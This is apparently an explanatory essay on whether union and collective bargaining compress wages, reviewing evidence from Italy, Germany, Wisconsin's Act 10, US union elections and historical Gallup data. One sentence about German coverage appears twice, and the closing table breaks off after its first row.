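Italian pay barely follows local productivity, so employment adjusts instead. Housing is cheaper in the South, so southerners with jobs can buy more with their wages than northerners can. This gives southerners without jobs a reason to stay and wait for one, which Boeri and colleagues describe as queueing. They argue that the Italian system narrows the spread of wages but can widen the spread of incomes, because people in the queue earn nothing.

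They then calculated what would happen if Italian pay and employment followed productivity as closely as they do in Germany. Southern wages would fall by 5.8 percent, or 52 cents an hour, and the share of southerners in work would rise by almost 13 percentage points. Total earnings would rise by 16.7 percent in the South and by about 7.5 percent in Italy as a whole. Southerners who have jobs now would be paid less, which helps explain why a union that represents them might oppose the change.

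This calculation assumes that bargaining is the reason the two countries differ. That is somewhat doubtful, because the table shows a larger gap in pay than in productivity within Germany, so something else probably holds eastern pay down too. Boeri and colleagues also cite a study of Italy, where self-employed people, who have no collective agreement, earn significantly more in cities than in the countryside, while employees do not. This suggests that collective agreements flatten pay across places, but it doesn't show how many jobs were lost as a result.

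### Workers the law left out

US law makes some low-paid workers outsiders. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector workers the right to bargain collectively, but it excludes farm and domestic workers, and until 1974 it excluded health care workers. Jäger and colleagues describe these as low-wage jobs that non-white workers traditionally did. The Act also exempts managers, who are at the other end of the pay scale. Farm workers can still form a union, but the Act doesn't oblige their employer to bargain with it.

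Lewis's figures on union coverage suggest how much this may have mattered. In 1929, unions covered less than half a percent of workers in each of car manufacturing, farming and private households. By 1953 they covered 80 percent in car manufacturing, but still less than half a percent in the other two. The law can't fully explain the difference, because a car plant with thousands of workers is far easier to organise than a household with one maid. But part of the reason unions were strongest among the better paid, as Friedman observed, was that Congress had denied protection to some of the worst paid. If union raises did push people out of factories, farm and household work were among the jobs left for them.

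Some governments have started to set pay for such workers in other ways. In 2018, Seattle created a wage board for domestic workers, with representatives of government, employers and workers.

Workers can also fall outside an agreement without being excluded by name. If a company hires its cleaners through a contractor, the company's agreement no longer applies to them. In Germany, the law requires an employer to apply an agreement's terms only to union members. Most employers pay non-members the same, but on average about 9 percent of workers at German workplaces with an agreement were outside it in 2018.

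### When uncovered pay rises

Unions may also raise the pay of people they don't cover. A non-union employer who pays $20 while union plants nearby pay $23 may raise pay to $21.50 to keep the staff from voting for a union. Economists call this the threat effect. The sociologists Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld propose that strong unions also spread norms of fair pay that non-union employers follow. According to the think tank CEPR (2011), they conclude that the decline of American unions since the early 1980s explains a fifth to a third of the growth in inequality, once they count the effects on non-union workers.

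A threat effect doesn't necessarily make pay more equal, because the result depends on which employers feel threatened. A car-parts maker might raise wages to keep a union out, but a farmer whose workers have no right to bargain has little reason to. *Trade Unions and Income Inequality*, a study of American families in 1970, supports this caution. When it deducted union wage gains from the earnings of union families, inequality among them rose by about 3 to 8 percent, so unions had narrowed incomes within that group. When it also included non-union families and allowed for the threat effect, the overall impact of unions was negligible.

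Spillovers can go in either direction, and the balance probably differs between countries. In the United States a union can organise one plant at a time, so the plant next door faces a real threat of unionisation, but displaced workers can also compete for jobs in the large non-union sector and push pay down there. In Italy agreements cover nearly everyone, so displaced workers have few uncovered jobs to move to, and the harm appears as unemployment, which a study of wages would miss. In France hardly any workers are uncovered, and those who are may be too unusual to reveal much.

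Selection can also make a spillover appear where none exists. Researchers often look for spillovers by checking whether uncovered workers earn more in places or industries with higher coverage. Suppose four firms of equal size pay 10, 15, 20 and 25 dollars an hour, an average of 17.50, and a union organises one of them without changing anyone's wage. If it organises the firm that pays 25, the average at the other three is 15, and the union appears to have lowered uncovered pay by 14 percent. If it organises the firm that pays 10, the uncovered average is 20, and the union appears to have raised uncovered pay by 14 percent.

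The two mistakes can occur in different countries, depending on which firms tend to have agreements, so estimates could be positive in one country and negative in another even if the true spillover were the same everywhere. Adjusting for schooling, sex and experience helps only if those characteristics capture how covered firms differ from others. A booming industry can also pay everyone well and attract a union, which makes the spillover look more positive than it is.

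A better approach is to find something that changes the threat of a union without changing which firms have one. Bryson's review describes an American study that used three methods, with mixed results. One method relied on changes in right-to-work laws, which stop unions from requiring the workers they represent to pay fees.

Countries where collective agreements cover more workers have more equal pay, but Jäger and colleagues find that the direct effect of agreements on covered workers explains little of that pattern. If collective bargaining explains the rest, it must work largely through the pay of people outside the agreements or through who gets covered. Otherwise, the pattern may come from something else these countries share, such as their party politics or welfare states.

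## The view that individual contracts reward contribution

Friedman worried about the people a union agreement leaves out, while defenders of individual pay worry more about the best workers it covers. If the five press operators in the earlier example contribute exactly what they first earned (10, 11, 12, 16 and 21 dollars an hour), a single rate of 14 dollars pays the best operator a third less than she contributes. Another plant could offer her 18 dollars and still make a profit on her work.

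### What a common rate could cost

If she takes the offer, the plant can afford to pay the other four a single rate of only 12.25 dollars. The 16-dollar operator then also has a reason to leave, and once he does, the plant is left with its three least productive workers, who are worth 11 dollars on average. This only happens if other employers can identify the good operators and will pay them accordingly. If every plant pays the standard rate, the best operator will probably stay, but she gains nothing by making more parts and may slow down.

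Pay differences can also steer people towards the jobs they do best. Suppose two schools each need a teacher, one for a class of struggling pupils and the other for a class of strong ones. Ana would raise test scores by 6 points in the struggling class and 3 in the strong one, while Ben would raise them by 4 in either. The pupils gain 10 points in total if Ana teaches the struggling class, and 7 if Ben does. When both schools pay the same, Ana may choose the one nearer her home. If the school with the struggling class can set pay individually, it can offer her more to come. Ana then earns more than Ben, and defenders of individual pay accept that inequality because it produces a better match.

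Individual contracts can let workers trade pay for time off, a better pension or more job security. Suppose an afternoon off each week costs an employer 4,000 dollars a year, and one worker would give up 6,000 dollars for it but her colleague only 2,000. If they negotiate separately, she can take the afternoon for a pay cut of 5,000 dollars, leaving her and the employer each 1,000 dollars better off, while her colleague keeps his full salary. A contract with identical terms for both would either prevent her trade or force him to accept one that leaves him worse off. With separate contracts, the two earn different amounts even though each prefers his or her own deal, so the spread of pay can exaggerate how unequal jobs are.

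A union could offer the same swap to everyone as an option, so the argument for tailored terms is strongest when people want things too unusual for a union to negotiate over.

### Wisconsin ends union pay schedules

Much of the recent American case for individual pay relies on Wisconsin's schoolteachers. The National Right to Work Committee's *Rewarding the Best Teachers Helps Kids Learn* quotes a description of the union salary schedule as a "straitjacket". The Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty's *New Act 10 Research Finds Merit Pay Attracts Better Teachers* and Marginal Revolution's *Pay For Performance Increases Performance (Water Runs Downhill)* (2024) also praise the results of Wisconsin getting rid of it. All three cite the Yale economist Barbara Biasi.

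Until 2011, each Wisconsin school district agreed on a salary schedule with its teachers' union. As is usual in the United States, the schedule based pay on experience and education rather than teaching quality. That year, the state legislature passed Act 10, which limited unions to negotiating over base pay and capped its growth at the rate of inflation. Districts could then set salaries without the union's consent and negotiate with individual teachers.

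The existing two-year agreements stayed in force until they expired. Districts had been on different negotiating calendars for years, so some gained their new freedom over pay earlier than others for effectively random reasons. An economist can therefore compare a district whose agreement has just expired with one still bound by its old pay schedule. Statewide events affect both districts, but only the first can change how it pays teachers.

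Besides loosening the rules on pay, Act 10 required unions to win a vote every year to keep representing teachers and stopped them from collecting dues automatically from paychecks. Teachers also had to put about 6 percent of their salary into their pensions, where before they had paid nothing.

### Which teachers moved

*The Labor Market for Teachers Under Different Pay Schemes* (Biasi, 2018) uses 2015 employee handbooks to examine how districts used their freedom. The handbooks came from 224 districts, which enrolled about 83 percent of the state's pupils. In 122 districts, the handbook still had a schedule based on seniority and education and mentioned no other bonuses. Biasi calls these seniority-pay districts and the other 102 flexible-pay districts.

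Biasi measured quality by value-added, a teacher's estimated effect on test scores after allowing for pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds. Wisconsin's records showed each teacher's school and grade but not which pupils she taught, so Biasi relied on teachers changing jobs. If fifth-grade scores at a school rise when a teacher arrives and fall when she leaves, she is probably good. This method can't separate colleagues who always teach the same grade together. When Biasi tried it on New York City data, which do link teachers to classrooms, it was less precise than the standard method but unbiased. Her measure covers only maths and reading teachers in grades 4 to 8, and it captures only what tests can pick up.

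The table gives her estimates of what changed after Act 10. In the last two rows, "more effective" teachers are those whose value-added was above the median before the reform.

| Change after Act 10 | Flexible-pay districts | Seniority-pay districts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for a teacher one standard deviation more effective | +0.48% | +0.14% |
| The same, for teachers with under ten years' experience | +1.37% | +0.15% |
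| Yearly chance of moving to the other type of district, more effective minus less effective teachers | −0.50 points | +0.34 points |
| Yearly chance of leaving Wisconsin's public schools, more effective minus less effective teachers | −1.79 points | −0.55 points |

The pay and exit figures for seniority-pay districts are statistically indistinguishable from zero. In flexible-pay districts, as defenders of individual pay would predict, more effective teachers earned more, were less likely to leave, and were more likely to arrive from elsewhere. Biasi puts the earlier rate of moves from seniority-pay to flexible-pay districts at 0.27 percent a year, so an extra 0.34 points is a large change relative to that rate. More effective teachers who made this move also got a raise about 4.5 percent larger than similar movers had before Act 10, while less effective ones got no significant increase.

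But the 0.48 percent reward for being effective was only about 250 dollars a year at the average salary in flexible-pay districts. Biasi points out that districts didn't calculate value-added. The administrators she interviewed were trying to reward qualities such as preparation and leadership, which may be only loosely related to test scores, so her figure could understate what good teachers gained. In a later summary of this research for Education Next, *Wisconsin’s Act 10, Flexible Pay, and the Impact on Teacher Labor Markets*, she adds that high value-added raised pay for men but not for women.

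The inequality was also small on average. Among teachers with similar experience and education, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of pay widened by roughly 300 dollars more in flexible-pay districts than in seniority-pay ones, if one applies her measure of dispersion to average salaries. Pay spread out much more in some districts. In Green Bay, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles for teachers with a master's degree and five or six years' experience grew from about 6,000 dollars to 13,100.

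Biasi illustrates the sorting with Appleton, which adopted flexible pay, and neighbouring Oshkosh, which didn't. In the four years after Act 10, ten teachers moved from Oshkosh to Appleton, up from four in the previous four years. All ten had above-median value-added, and their pay rose by 16 percent on average. Five teachers moved the other way, all with below-median value-added.

In this example, good teachers may have moved to Appleton because it rewarded quality, or just because it paid more and could pick whom to hire. After the reform, a teacher with a master's degree and four years' experience could earn between 44,000 and 68,000 dollars in Appleton and between 39,000 and 43,000 in Oshkosh, so even the lowest salary for such a teacher in Appleton was above the highest in Oshkosh.

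### How much teaching improved

Few teachers move or quit in any year, so the workforce changed slowly. Biasi estimates that by 2015, arrivals and departures had raised average teacher quality in flexible-pay districts by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations relative to other districts. When she also allowed each teacher's value-added to change, the total gain was 0.11, and she attributes roughly a third of it to greater effort. The evidence on effort is weaker than the evidence on sorting. Her estimate for teachers who stayed was about 0.10, but it was not statistically significant in the full sample, and it fell to 0.05 when she compared each teacher with that teacher's own earlier record.

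In the working paper, Biasi compared the two groups of districts before and after 2011. In the published version (Biasi 2021), she used the expiry dates of the agreements instead and reached similar conclusions. In Education Next, she puts the gain in pupils' test scores at 5 percent of a standard deviation over five years. For comparison, she cites a study in which cutting classes from 22–25 pupils to 13–17 raised scores by 20 percent of a standard deviation.

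Expiry dates make the timing of the reform close to random, but each district still chose whether to drop its schedule. The districts that did were wealthier and more often suburban, and already paid about 2,100 dollars more. Biasi replies that teacher quality in the two groups had followed the same trend before 2011, and that the differences she could observe between them stayed constant afterwards. She calculates that differences she couldn't observe would explain at most 7 percent of the change in who taught there. That calculation relies on the untestable assumption that unobserved differences work much as observed ones do.

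Economists disagree more sharply about what Act 10 did to Wisconsin's schools overall. Baron (2018), in *The Effect of Teachers' Unions on Student Achievement*, also used the expiry dates and found that the law lowered average test scores by about 20 percent of a standard deviation in the short run. Baron estimated the effect of the whole law, including weaker unions, so the result could hold even if flexible-pay districts did better than seniority-pay ones. But Biasi and Sandholtz (2025), in *The Political Consequences of Controversial Education Reform*, also used the staggered expiry dates and found that the reform raised scores, which is hard to reconcile with Baron's result. One possible explanation is that the early years were unusually disruptive because many teachers retired at once.

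Better teaching may also have come from weaker unions more than from individual pay. Foy (2025), in *Selection and Performance in Teachers' Unions*, found that pupils did better after a district's union lost its right to represent teachers, and that the improvement didn't come from changes in who taught. Biasi found that unions in flexible-pay and seniority-pay districts won their yearly votes at similar rates, so loss of representation probably doesn't explain the difference between her two groups. But Foy's finding makes it risky to attribute every improvement after Act 10 to flexible pay.

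### If every district paid this way

Part of what flexible-pay districts gained, seniority-pay districts lost. A simple version of the Roy model, which economists use to predict who chooses which job, shows why this matters. Suppose a seniority-pay district pays every teacher with the same credentials a salary a, and a flexible-pay district pays a + bq, where q is the number of standard deviations by which a teacher's effectiveness exceeds the average. If moving costs c, a teacher in a seniority-pay district will move when

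$$bq > c .$$

With b at 2,000 dollars and c at 3,000, teachers more than 1.5 standard deviations above average move in, and those more than 1.5 below average move out. Once every district pays a + bq, nobody gains by moving, so the sorting stops. Biasi simulated this case with a more detailed model fitted to Wisconsin and found a much smaller improvement in the workforce, which came entirely from less effective teachers quitting the public schools.

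Her simulation leaves out effort and assumes that flexible pay doesn't change who becomes a teacher. Over a longer period, changes in who becomes a teacher could be the most important effect. Biasi cites Hoxby and Leigh (2004), who attribute most of the decline since 1960 in high-performing people entering American teaching to the pay compression that came with unions. In Wisconsin, though, she found no change by 2015 in the selectivity of the colleges that new teachers had attended.

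The matching argument also has some support. *Equilibrium in the Market for Public School Teachers*, by Biasi, Fu and Stromme, models teachers who differ, like Ana and Ben, in which pupils they teach best. It finds that letting districts control pay would be more efficient, all else equal. But the school that needs Ana most may not be able to afford her. The same research indicates that flexible pay could reduce disadvantaged pupils' access to effective teachers, unless the state gives the districts that serve them extra money for bonuses. In the American Economic Association's *Performance pay* (2021), Biasi said her results were a reason for caution about flexible pay without corrections.

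### Trading pay for other terms

After Act 10, the share of eligible teachers who retired each year rose from 15 to 34 percent. Biasi compared when different parts of the law took effect and found that teachers responded more to a cut in their current salary than to an equivalent cut in their future pension. Many might therefore have welcomed a higher salary in exchange for a smaller pension.

That is a weak argument for individual contracts, because a union could negotiate the same swap for everyone. Individual terms are better only if teachers want different things, and Act 10 didn't let each teacher choose her own mix of salary and pension.

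German employers offer some choice of this kind. Caldwell and colleagues asked firms whether flexible work, commuting and moving costs, training or childcare were easier to adjust than wages. Firms that said yes still bargained over base wages in much the same way as the rest, so these extras seem to add to pay bargaining rather than replace it.

### Firms that bargain in Germany

Caldwell and colleagues found that German firms that bargained with individuals were not larger, older or richer in assets per worker than those that didn't, and did not pay higher average wages. If individual pay attracts and motivates the best workers, firms that use it should do well. Several economic models also predict that more productive firms will choose to bargain with individuals. Any benefit from bargaining should have widened the differences between the two groups, because firms that gained from it would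 also have grown.

This counts against the idea that firms that bargain individually are generally better. It isn't strong evidence about productivity, since age, size and assets are crude measures of what workers produce. Firms also choose how to set pay, so a struggling firm might bargain individually to keep its staff and do better than it otherwise would.

The result is even less informative about merit pay. Caldwell and colleagues count a firm as bargaining only if it pays different amounts to people in the same position whom it considers equally productive. A firm that pays its best machinist 20 percent more because she makes 20 percent more parts, and would pay anyone else with her output the same, isn't bargaining by this definition. Their evidence is therefore about pay differences between workers the employer considers equally productive, whereas pay differences in Biasi's flexible-pay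 districts could reflect contribution, bargaining, or both.

Employers can also bargain individually without rewarding contribution. A 2018 study by Willén, which Biasi cites, found that when Sweden introduced individual wage bargaining for public school teachers, no pay gap opened between better and worse teachers and pupils' results didn't change.

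## Whether bargaining itself causes the narrowing

Freeman and the defenders of individual pay disagree about whether workers in the same job should earn the same, but both assume that unions narrow the spread of pay. Workers under an agreement might have earned similar amounts without one. Freeman could answer this objection only with interviews and voting patterns. Later economists have followed workers from job to job, compared workplaces where a union narrowly won a vote with those where it narrowly lost, and studied changes in law that made unions easier to form.

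### Why covered workers may be alike anyway

Suppose a union plant pays every machinist 20 dollars an hour. In non-union plants, machinists who left school early average 15 dollars and those with a diploma average 25, but some in each group are worth several dollars more or less. The union plant has to pay early leavers 20 dollars, so it hires only the unusually good ones, who are worth that much. Most machinists with a diploma can earn more elsewhere, so the ones who take the job are worth only about 22 dollars and accept 20 because they like its security.

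Without a union, these machinists would have earned within 2 dollars of each other. A researcher who can see only their schooling would expect a gap of 10 dollars between the two groups, find none, and credit the union with removing all 10. Four-fifths of that apparent narrowing comes from who works at the plant.

For workers with observed skill p, the error looks like this:

$$\text{measured premium}(p) = \Delta(p) + \theta(p)$$

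Here Δ is the true premium, and θ is how much more productive covered workers are than uncovered workers with the same observed skill. In the example, θ is +5 dollars for early leavers and −3 dollars for machinists with a diploma. When θ falls as observed skill rises, the measured premium falls faster than the true premium, so the estimate of compression is too high.

Card and colleagues call this a two-sided view of selection, because employers turn away the least productive workers and the most productive workers turn down the job. They cite a 1982 study by John Abowd and Henry Farber, who had data on which workers wanted a union job and which held one. More experienced workers were less likely to want a union job, but those who did were more likely to get one.

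If both sides are choosy, coverage should be highest among workers in the middle of the pay scale. In the American private sector, Jäger and colleagues find coverage of 6 percent in the bottom third of expected wages, 11 percent in the middle third and 10 percent in the top third. Coverage also peaks in the middle in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. But it is flat across the pay scale in Germany, rises from 31 to 37 percent in Britain, and dips only at the top in Finland, from 97 to 94 percent. Selection therefore probably distorts the estimates differently across countries.

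### Following workers who change jobs

A machinist who moves from a non-union plant to a union one keeps the same skills, including those that surveys don't record. If such moves raise pay more for workers with little schooling than for workers with a lot, hidden differences between union and non-union workers are less likely to explain the narrower spread of union pay.

It is hard to estimate the union wage premium from workers who change union status, because few people change in any year and some survey answers are wrong. Suppose an economist interviews 1,000 workers twice, a year apart. Each time 200 belong to a union, because 20 people leave and 20 join between the interviews. If 2 percent of the answers are wrong, about 38 of the 960 people whose status stayed the same will appear to have changed it. The survey will correctly record about the same number of real changers. Since half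 of the apparent changers never changed status, a true premium of 20 percent would be measured as 10 percent. The same errors would only reduce the premium from 20 percent to about 18 in a one-off comparison of members and non-members.

In a 1984 study, Freeman followed individual workers over time and still found more equal pay in union jobs, but the effect was smaller than in comparisons of different workers at a single point. Card and colleagues think misreported union status explains at least part of the difference between the two estimates.

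Card (1996), in *The Effect of Unions on the Structure of Wages*, corrected for both problems. He used a large panel from the Current Population Survey, the main American labour force survey, to estimate the union effect separately for five skill groups. Unions raised wages more for workers with less observed skill. He also found the kind of selection in the machinist example. Among workers with little observed skill, union members had more hidden skill than non-members, and among the highly skilled they had less.

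An earlier version of the research, Card's *The Effect of Unions on the Distribution of Wages*, reported that simple comparisons put the union premium at over 30 percent for lower-paid workers and 10 percent for higher-paid ones. Part of that difference was a real effect of unions and part was selection. Card and colleagues calculate from the 1996 results that unions lowered the variance of American men's wages by about 7 percent in the late 1980s, somewhat less than in estimates that ignore hidden skill.

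In a 1993 study, Thomas Lemieux found the same pattern of selection among Canadian men and estimated that unions lowered the variance of their pay by about 15 percent. Among women, however, the union premium did not fall systematically with skill, and the low-skilled were less likely to be covered by a union agreement, so on balance unions made women's pay less equal.

These studies rely on people who change union status, who may be unusual. Someone who leaves a job by choice often has a better offer, and pay can be unsettled just before and after a move. The method also assumes that union and non-union employers reward hidden skill equally, which is doubtful if unions flatten pay. Lemieux relaxed this assumption in a 1998 study of Canadian men who had lost their jobs involuntarily. He again found that unions flattened the reward for both observed and hidden skill, and estimated that they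 reduced the variance of pay by about 17 percent.

Employers, like workers, differ between union and non-union jobs. Jäger and colleagues describe a 2024 Canadian study by Beauregard, Lemieux, Messacar and Saggio, who linked workers to the firms that employed them. Unionised firms paid about 15 percent more, but 40 percent of that premium arose because more productive firms were more likely to have a union. The study also separated out the part of pay that workers carry from one employer to the next, and found that it varied less in union jobs.

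### Close union elections

American workers usually vote on a union by secret ballot. A plant where 51 of 100 workers vote for the union is probably much like one where 49 do, but only the first plant's employer has to bargain. If chance decides who wins these close votes, comparing the two plants is almost as good as an experiment.

DiNardo and Lee (2004), in *Economic Impacts of New Unionization on Private Sector Employers*, made this comparison for employers that faced elections between 1984 and 1999. Unions that barely won were as likely to get a contract as unions that won easily, while those that barely lost had little chance of getting one. But the effect of a narrow win on wages was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a rise of 2 percent in the seven years after the vote.

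This seems to contradict the large premiums in household surveys. One explanation is that the surveys cover both recent unions and much older ones, whereas the election comparisons cover only new unions, formed when unions were weak. Employers had become more willing to replace strikers, for example, which weakened the threat of a strike. DiNardo and Lee also looked for a threat effect, which would hide part of the union's impact, and found no sign of a large one.

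Unions can narrow the spread of pay even when their effect on average pay is zero. When the five press operators in the earlier example moved from individual wages to a single rate of 14 dollars, their average pay stayed the same, but the differences between their wages disappeared.

Frandsen (2010), in *Union Wage Setting and the Distribution of Employees' Earnings*, looked for such a change. He matched union elections from 1992 to 2001 with government earnings records for more than 1.5 million people who worked at the plants when the votes took place. Like DiNardo and Lee, he found little effect on average earnings. But a union win raised the lower end of the earnings distribution by about 25 log points, or roughly 28 percent, and reduced earnings at the very top. (A log point is a difference of 0.01 in the log of pay.)

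Simple comparisons in his data can also be misleading. In the year that began six months after the election, full-time workers at plants where the union won earned nearly $3,300 more than those at plants where it lost. But they had already been earning nearly $5,000 more before the election. Most of these gaps disappeared when he looked only at close elections.

Frandsen's explanation for why unions favour the low paid differs slightly from the median-voter argument. A union trying to win an election can promise only so much in raises without putting the employer out of business. If union dues are 2 percent of pay, a raise of just over 20 cents an hour wins the vote of a worker earning 10 dollars an hour, but a worker earning 40 dollars needs over 80 cents. The union can therefore win more votes with the same amount of money by promising raises to low-paid workers. In the model, the narrowing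 should also weaken over time, because the employer can gradually replace workers who cost more than they produce. Earnings in the first year or so after a vote may therefore overstate the lasting effect.

A more serious problem is that the outcomes of close elections may not be random. DiNardo and Lee had argued that nobody can know the exact count in a secret ballot until it is over, and they saw no suspicious jump in the number of narrow wins. Frandsen (2021), in *The Surprising Impacts of Unionization*, found substantial non-random selection or manipulation in close elections. The rules leave some room for this, since either side can file objections after the count and the labour board can order a new election.

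After allowing for it, he found that unionisation substantially lowered employment, average earnings and the chance that a workplace survived. Average earnings fell because older and higher-paid workers left, while younger ones joined or stayed. These changes in the workforce make the narrowing harder to interpret. If a plant's best-paid machinist leaves for a non-union plant at the same wage, pay becomes more equal at the first plant but not across the economy.

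Wang and Young (2022), in *Unionization, Employer Opposition, and Establishment Closure*, studied elections from 1981 to 2005, including clear victories as well as close votes. They also found that unionisation reduced employment and made workplaces more likely to close, especially in manufacturing. A study of pay at surviving workplaces would miss the workers whose workplaces closed.

The kind of union that wins may matter too. In France several unions compete to represent the same workplace, and Jäger and colleagues cite evidence that wages were lower where more radical unions represented workers and higher where moderate ones did. The average effect across all unions can therefore be close to zero even if individual unions have large effects.

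### The growth of American unions after 1935

Union elections since the 1980s show what new unions do when unions are weak. To study unions at their strongest, economists had to find older data, because the Current Population Survey didn't ask about membership until 1973. In *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021) used opinion polls. Gallup had regularly asked whether anyone in a household belonged to a union, and its polls and other surveys together provided about 980,000 responses going back to 1936.

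Union households had incomes 10 to 20 log points (roughly 10 to 22 percent) higher than similar non-union households. This premium was larger for non-white and less educated households, and it stayed fairly steady even as union membership changed a great deal. Union and non-union households had similar education before the Second World War and again in recent decades, but from the 1940s to the 1960s union households were much less educated and more often non-white. If the premium came mostly from who joined, it would probably have changed as the membership changed.

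To estimate how unions affected inequality, Farber and colleagues gave each union household the income of a similar non-union household. They then recalculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all households have the same income and 1 when one household has everything. On this calculation, the growth of unions explains over a quarter of the fall in inequality between 1936 and 1968, and their decline explains over a tenth of the rise since then.

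That calculation could still suffer from hidden selection, so they also used two changes in government policy. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 (the Wagner Act), which the Supreme Court upheld in 1937, made unions easier to form. During the war, the National War Labor Board promoted unions at firms with defence contracts. States whose existing industries made them more exposed to these policies gained more union members, and their inequality fell further. Using only the union growth that came from these policies removes the influence of workers' own reasons for joining.

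War production could have narrowed pay without unions, by raising demand for less educated factory workers. Farber and colleagues reply that its effects on each state's mix of industries soon faded, while the gains in union membership lasted. They also looked at the Korean War, when defence production rose again but the government didn't promote unions in the same way. In the states that gained defence work, neither union membership nor equality increased.

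This is probably the best evidence that unions reduced inequality across a whole economy, but it has some weaknesses. The early Gallup polls reached too many well-off people and too few Southerners, particularly Black Southerners. Farber and colleagues reweighted the responses to match the census, but that can't fully correct for people whom Gallup hardly interviewed. The polls also measured family income, which can include the pay of a spouse who isn't in a union. Finally, the policy results apply to the mid-twentieth century, as Farber and colleagues point out, and a union formed today may achieve less.

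### Changing the agreement when most workers have one

Selection into coverage matters less when nearly everyone is covered and only the type of agreement changes. Several Scandinavian countries had national wage bargaining from the 1950s to the early 1980s, then moved towards bargaining by industry or firm. Jäger and colleagues cite a 2013 study of this change in Denmark by Christian Dahl, Daniel le Maire and Jakob Munch, who found that more centralised bargaining had compressed wages more.

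The Danish result suggests that the level at which a union negotiates affects the spread of pay. But it compares two forms of collective bargaining, so it can't show how either differs from individual bargaining. Firms and occupations may also have moved to local bargaining for reasons connected with their pay.

Italy provides a similar case. From 1975, a national rule called the *scala mobile* ("sliding scale") raised every worker's pay by the same cash amount every three months to keep up with prices. If one worker earns 1,000 a month and another earns 3,000, an extra 100 for each means the better-paid worker earns about 2.8 times as much as the other, down from three times. In years of high inflation, these rises added up and narrowed the spread of pay. Lower inflation and later reforms weakened the rule, and inequality rose from the mid-1980s.

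Jäger and colleagues also report that the spread of Italian pay grew from the 1980s to the early 2000s entirely because of wider differences in pay between job titles. National agreements set minimum pay for each job title, so both the timing of the growth and where it occurred suggest that the agreements caused it. But technology may also have raised the value of skilled jobs during those years, and a comparison over time in one country can't separate the two effects.

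### Comparing countries

Jäger and colleagues apply a single method to many countries, estimating for each the premium and compression in the formula at the start. They put the number of advanced economies at 18, although their charts show 26 countries.

Compression averages 0.13, but the estimates reach about 0.34 in Bulgaria and the western United States, are just below 0.11 in the Netherlands and Finland, and are not positive in a few countries.

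Pay compression among covered workers is not significantly related to union coverage. It tends to be slightly weaker where coverage is higher, the opposite of what one might expect from a stronger union movement. The union pay premium, however, falls as coverage rises, from around 20 log points in the United States to about zero in the countries with the highest coverage.

Countries with high coverage could still have more equal pay because the same compression applies to more people. Judging by the formula, this effect is small. If the variance of expected log wages is 0.1, which is between the German and American figures, compression of 0.13 at full coverage lowers that variance by about 0.024. The variance of actual log wages is 0.22 higher in the United States than in Germany, a gap about nine times as large as that reduction.

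The formula includes only the pay differences that sex, education and experience predict, so Jäger and colleagues also use a second method that includes all pay differences. To estimate pay without agreements, they use the actual wages of uncovered workers and give more weight to those who resemble covered workers. To estimate pay with full coverage, they use the wages of covered workers and give more weight to those who resemble uncovered workers. The table shows the variance of log wages in each case.

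| | No coverage | Actual coverage | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Germany | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Full coverage would make American pay considerably more equal. But removing every agreement in both countries would leave the gap between them at 0.24, slightly larger than it is now. More generally, pay in countries with high coverage would be relatively equal even if covered workers earned what similar uncovered workers do, so the direct effect of agreements explains little of the link between coverage and equality.

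Shared politics could explain the rest of the link between collective bargaining and narrower pay gaps. Card and colleagues point out that the Scandinavian union movements had close ties to social democratic parties that also wanted equality, so it would be hard to separate the effects of bargaining from those of government.

Spillovers could also explain the narrowing, but selection makes them hard to measure. Jäger and colleagues find small or even negative spillovers in high-coverage countries, and suspect that the remaining uncovered workers there are less productive. The German premium could be anywhere from 0.15 to nearly 0.40, depending on the assumed size of the spillover.

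They also tried assuming the same spillover everywhere, with uncovered pay rising by 0.25 log points when a local labour market goes from no coverage to full coverage. This made the premium look much larger in high-coverage countries, but it did no better at explaining why pay there is more equal. That may be because such a spillover raises all uncovered pay in a local market by the same percentage, which leaves the relative differences unchanged. To explain the pattern, agreements would have to raise low uncovered wages more than high ones, perhaps through minimum wages or ideas about fair pay.

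There is a similar puzzle in American history. Jäger and colleagues cite a finding by Farber and colleagues that a 10 percent rise in union density lowers the Gini coefficient by 0.005 through its direct effect on union households. The overall relationship over time implies a fall of 0.03, six times as much. Unions may have narrowed the spread of pay well beyond their own members, or other changes in the same years may account for the difference.

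Jäger and colleagues say their comparison can't establish cause and effect. It covers few countries and has no equivalent of a close election or a change in the law that would help isolate the effect of bargaining. The European data also count everyone at a workplace as covered if most people there are, which mislabels some managers and other well-paid staff. In Germany, a fair number of well-paid employees earn more than the agreement provides and fall outside it, even in a sample that excludes managerial occupations.

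n Germany, a fair number of well-paid employees earn more than the agreement provides and fall outside it, even after the sample leaves out people in managerial occupations.

### What would settle the question

The studies of individual workers, the 2010 election study and the historical evidence all indicate that unions have narrowed pay among the people they cover, at least among men in North America, but by less than simple comparisons suggest. Their findings on average pay and jobs conflict, and none shows convincingly how far the narrowing extends beyond covered workers.

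Jäger and colleagues recommend looking for policies that change coverage across a whole region or industry for reasons unrelated to pay. Suppose a government decided to extend agreements to every industry, but could process only a few each year and drew lots for the order. Researchers could then compare industries drawn early with those still waiting. They would need to follow everyone who worked in each industry at the start, including people who later lost their jobs or left for uncovered firms, because departures alone could narrow the spread among those who stayed. They would also need to track uncovered workers in nearby industries, and compare regions where, by chance, many industries were drawn early with regions where few were.

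Portugal's sudden halt to extensions in 2011 came close to this, but it involved only a few dozen agreements during a recession.

Even the ideal study would also need data on how employers set pay where there was no agreement. Without it, the comparison group would still mix people who bargained individually with people who took a posted wage. Researchers would have to ask uncovered workers or their employers whether pay was negotiable before the agreement arrived, and then compare each group separately with covered workers.

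## Why pay differs when workers bargain one by one

A standard rate removes pay differences between equally productive workers in the same job. How much this narrows the spread of pay depends on why individual bargains differ and by how much.

### Splitting the surplus

Say two machinists at the same plant each produce 30 dollars an hour for it and could earn 20 dollars elsewhere. At any wage between 20 and 30, a machinist and her employer both do better than they would with no deal. The 10 dollars between those figures are the surplus, and bargaining decides who gets how much of it. If p is what she produces, d is her outside option and α is her share of the surplus, her wage is

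$$w = d + \alpha\,(p-d).$$

With an equal split, α is one half and she earns 25 dollars. The table shows what the second machinist, who is just as productive, would earn if one thing about her situation were different.

| What differs for the second machinist | Her wage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.00 |
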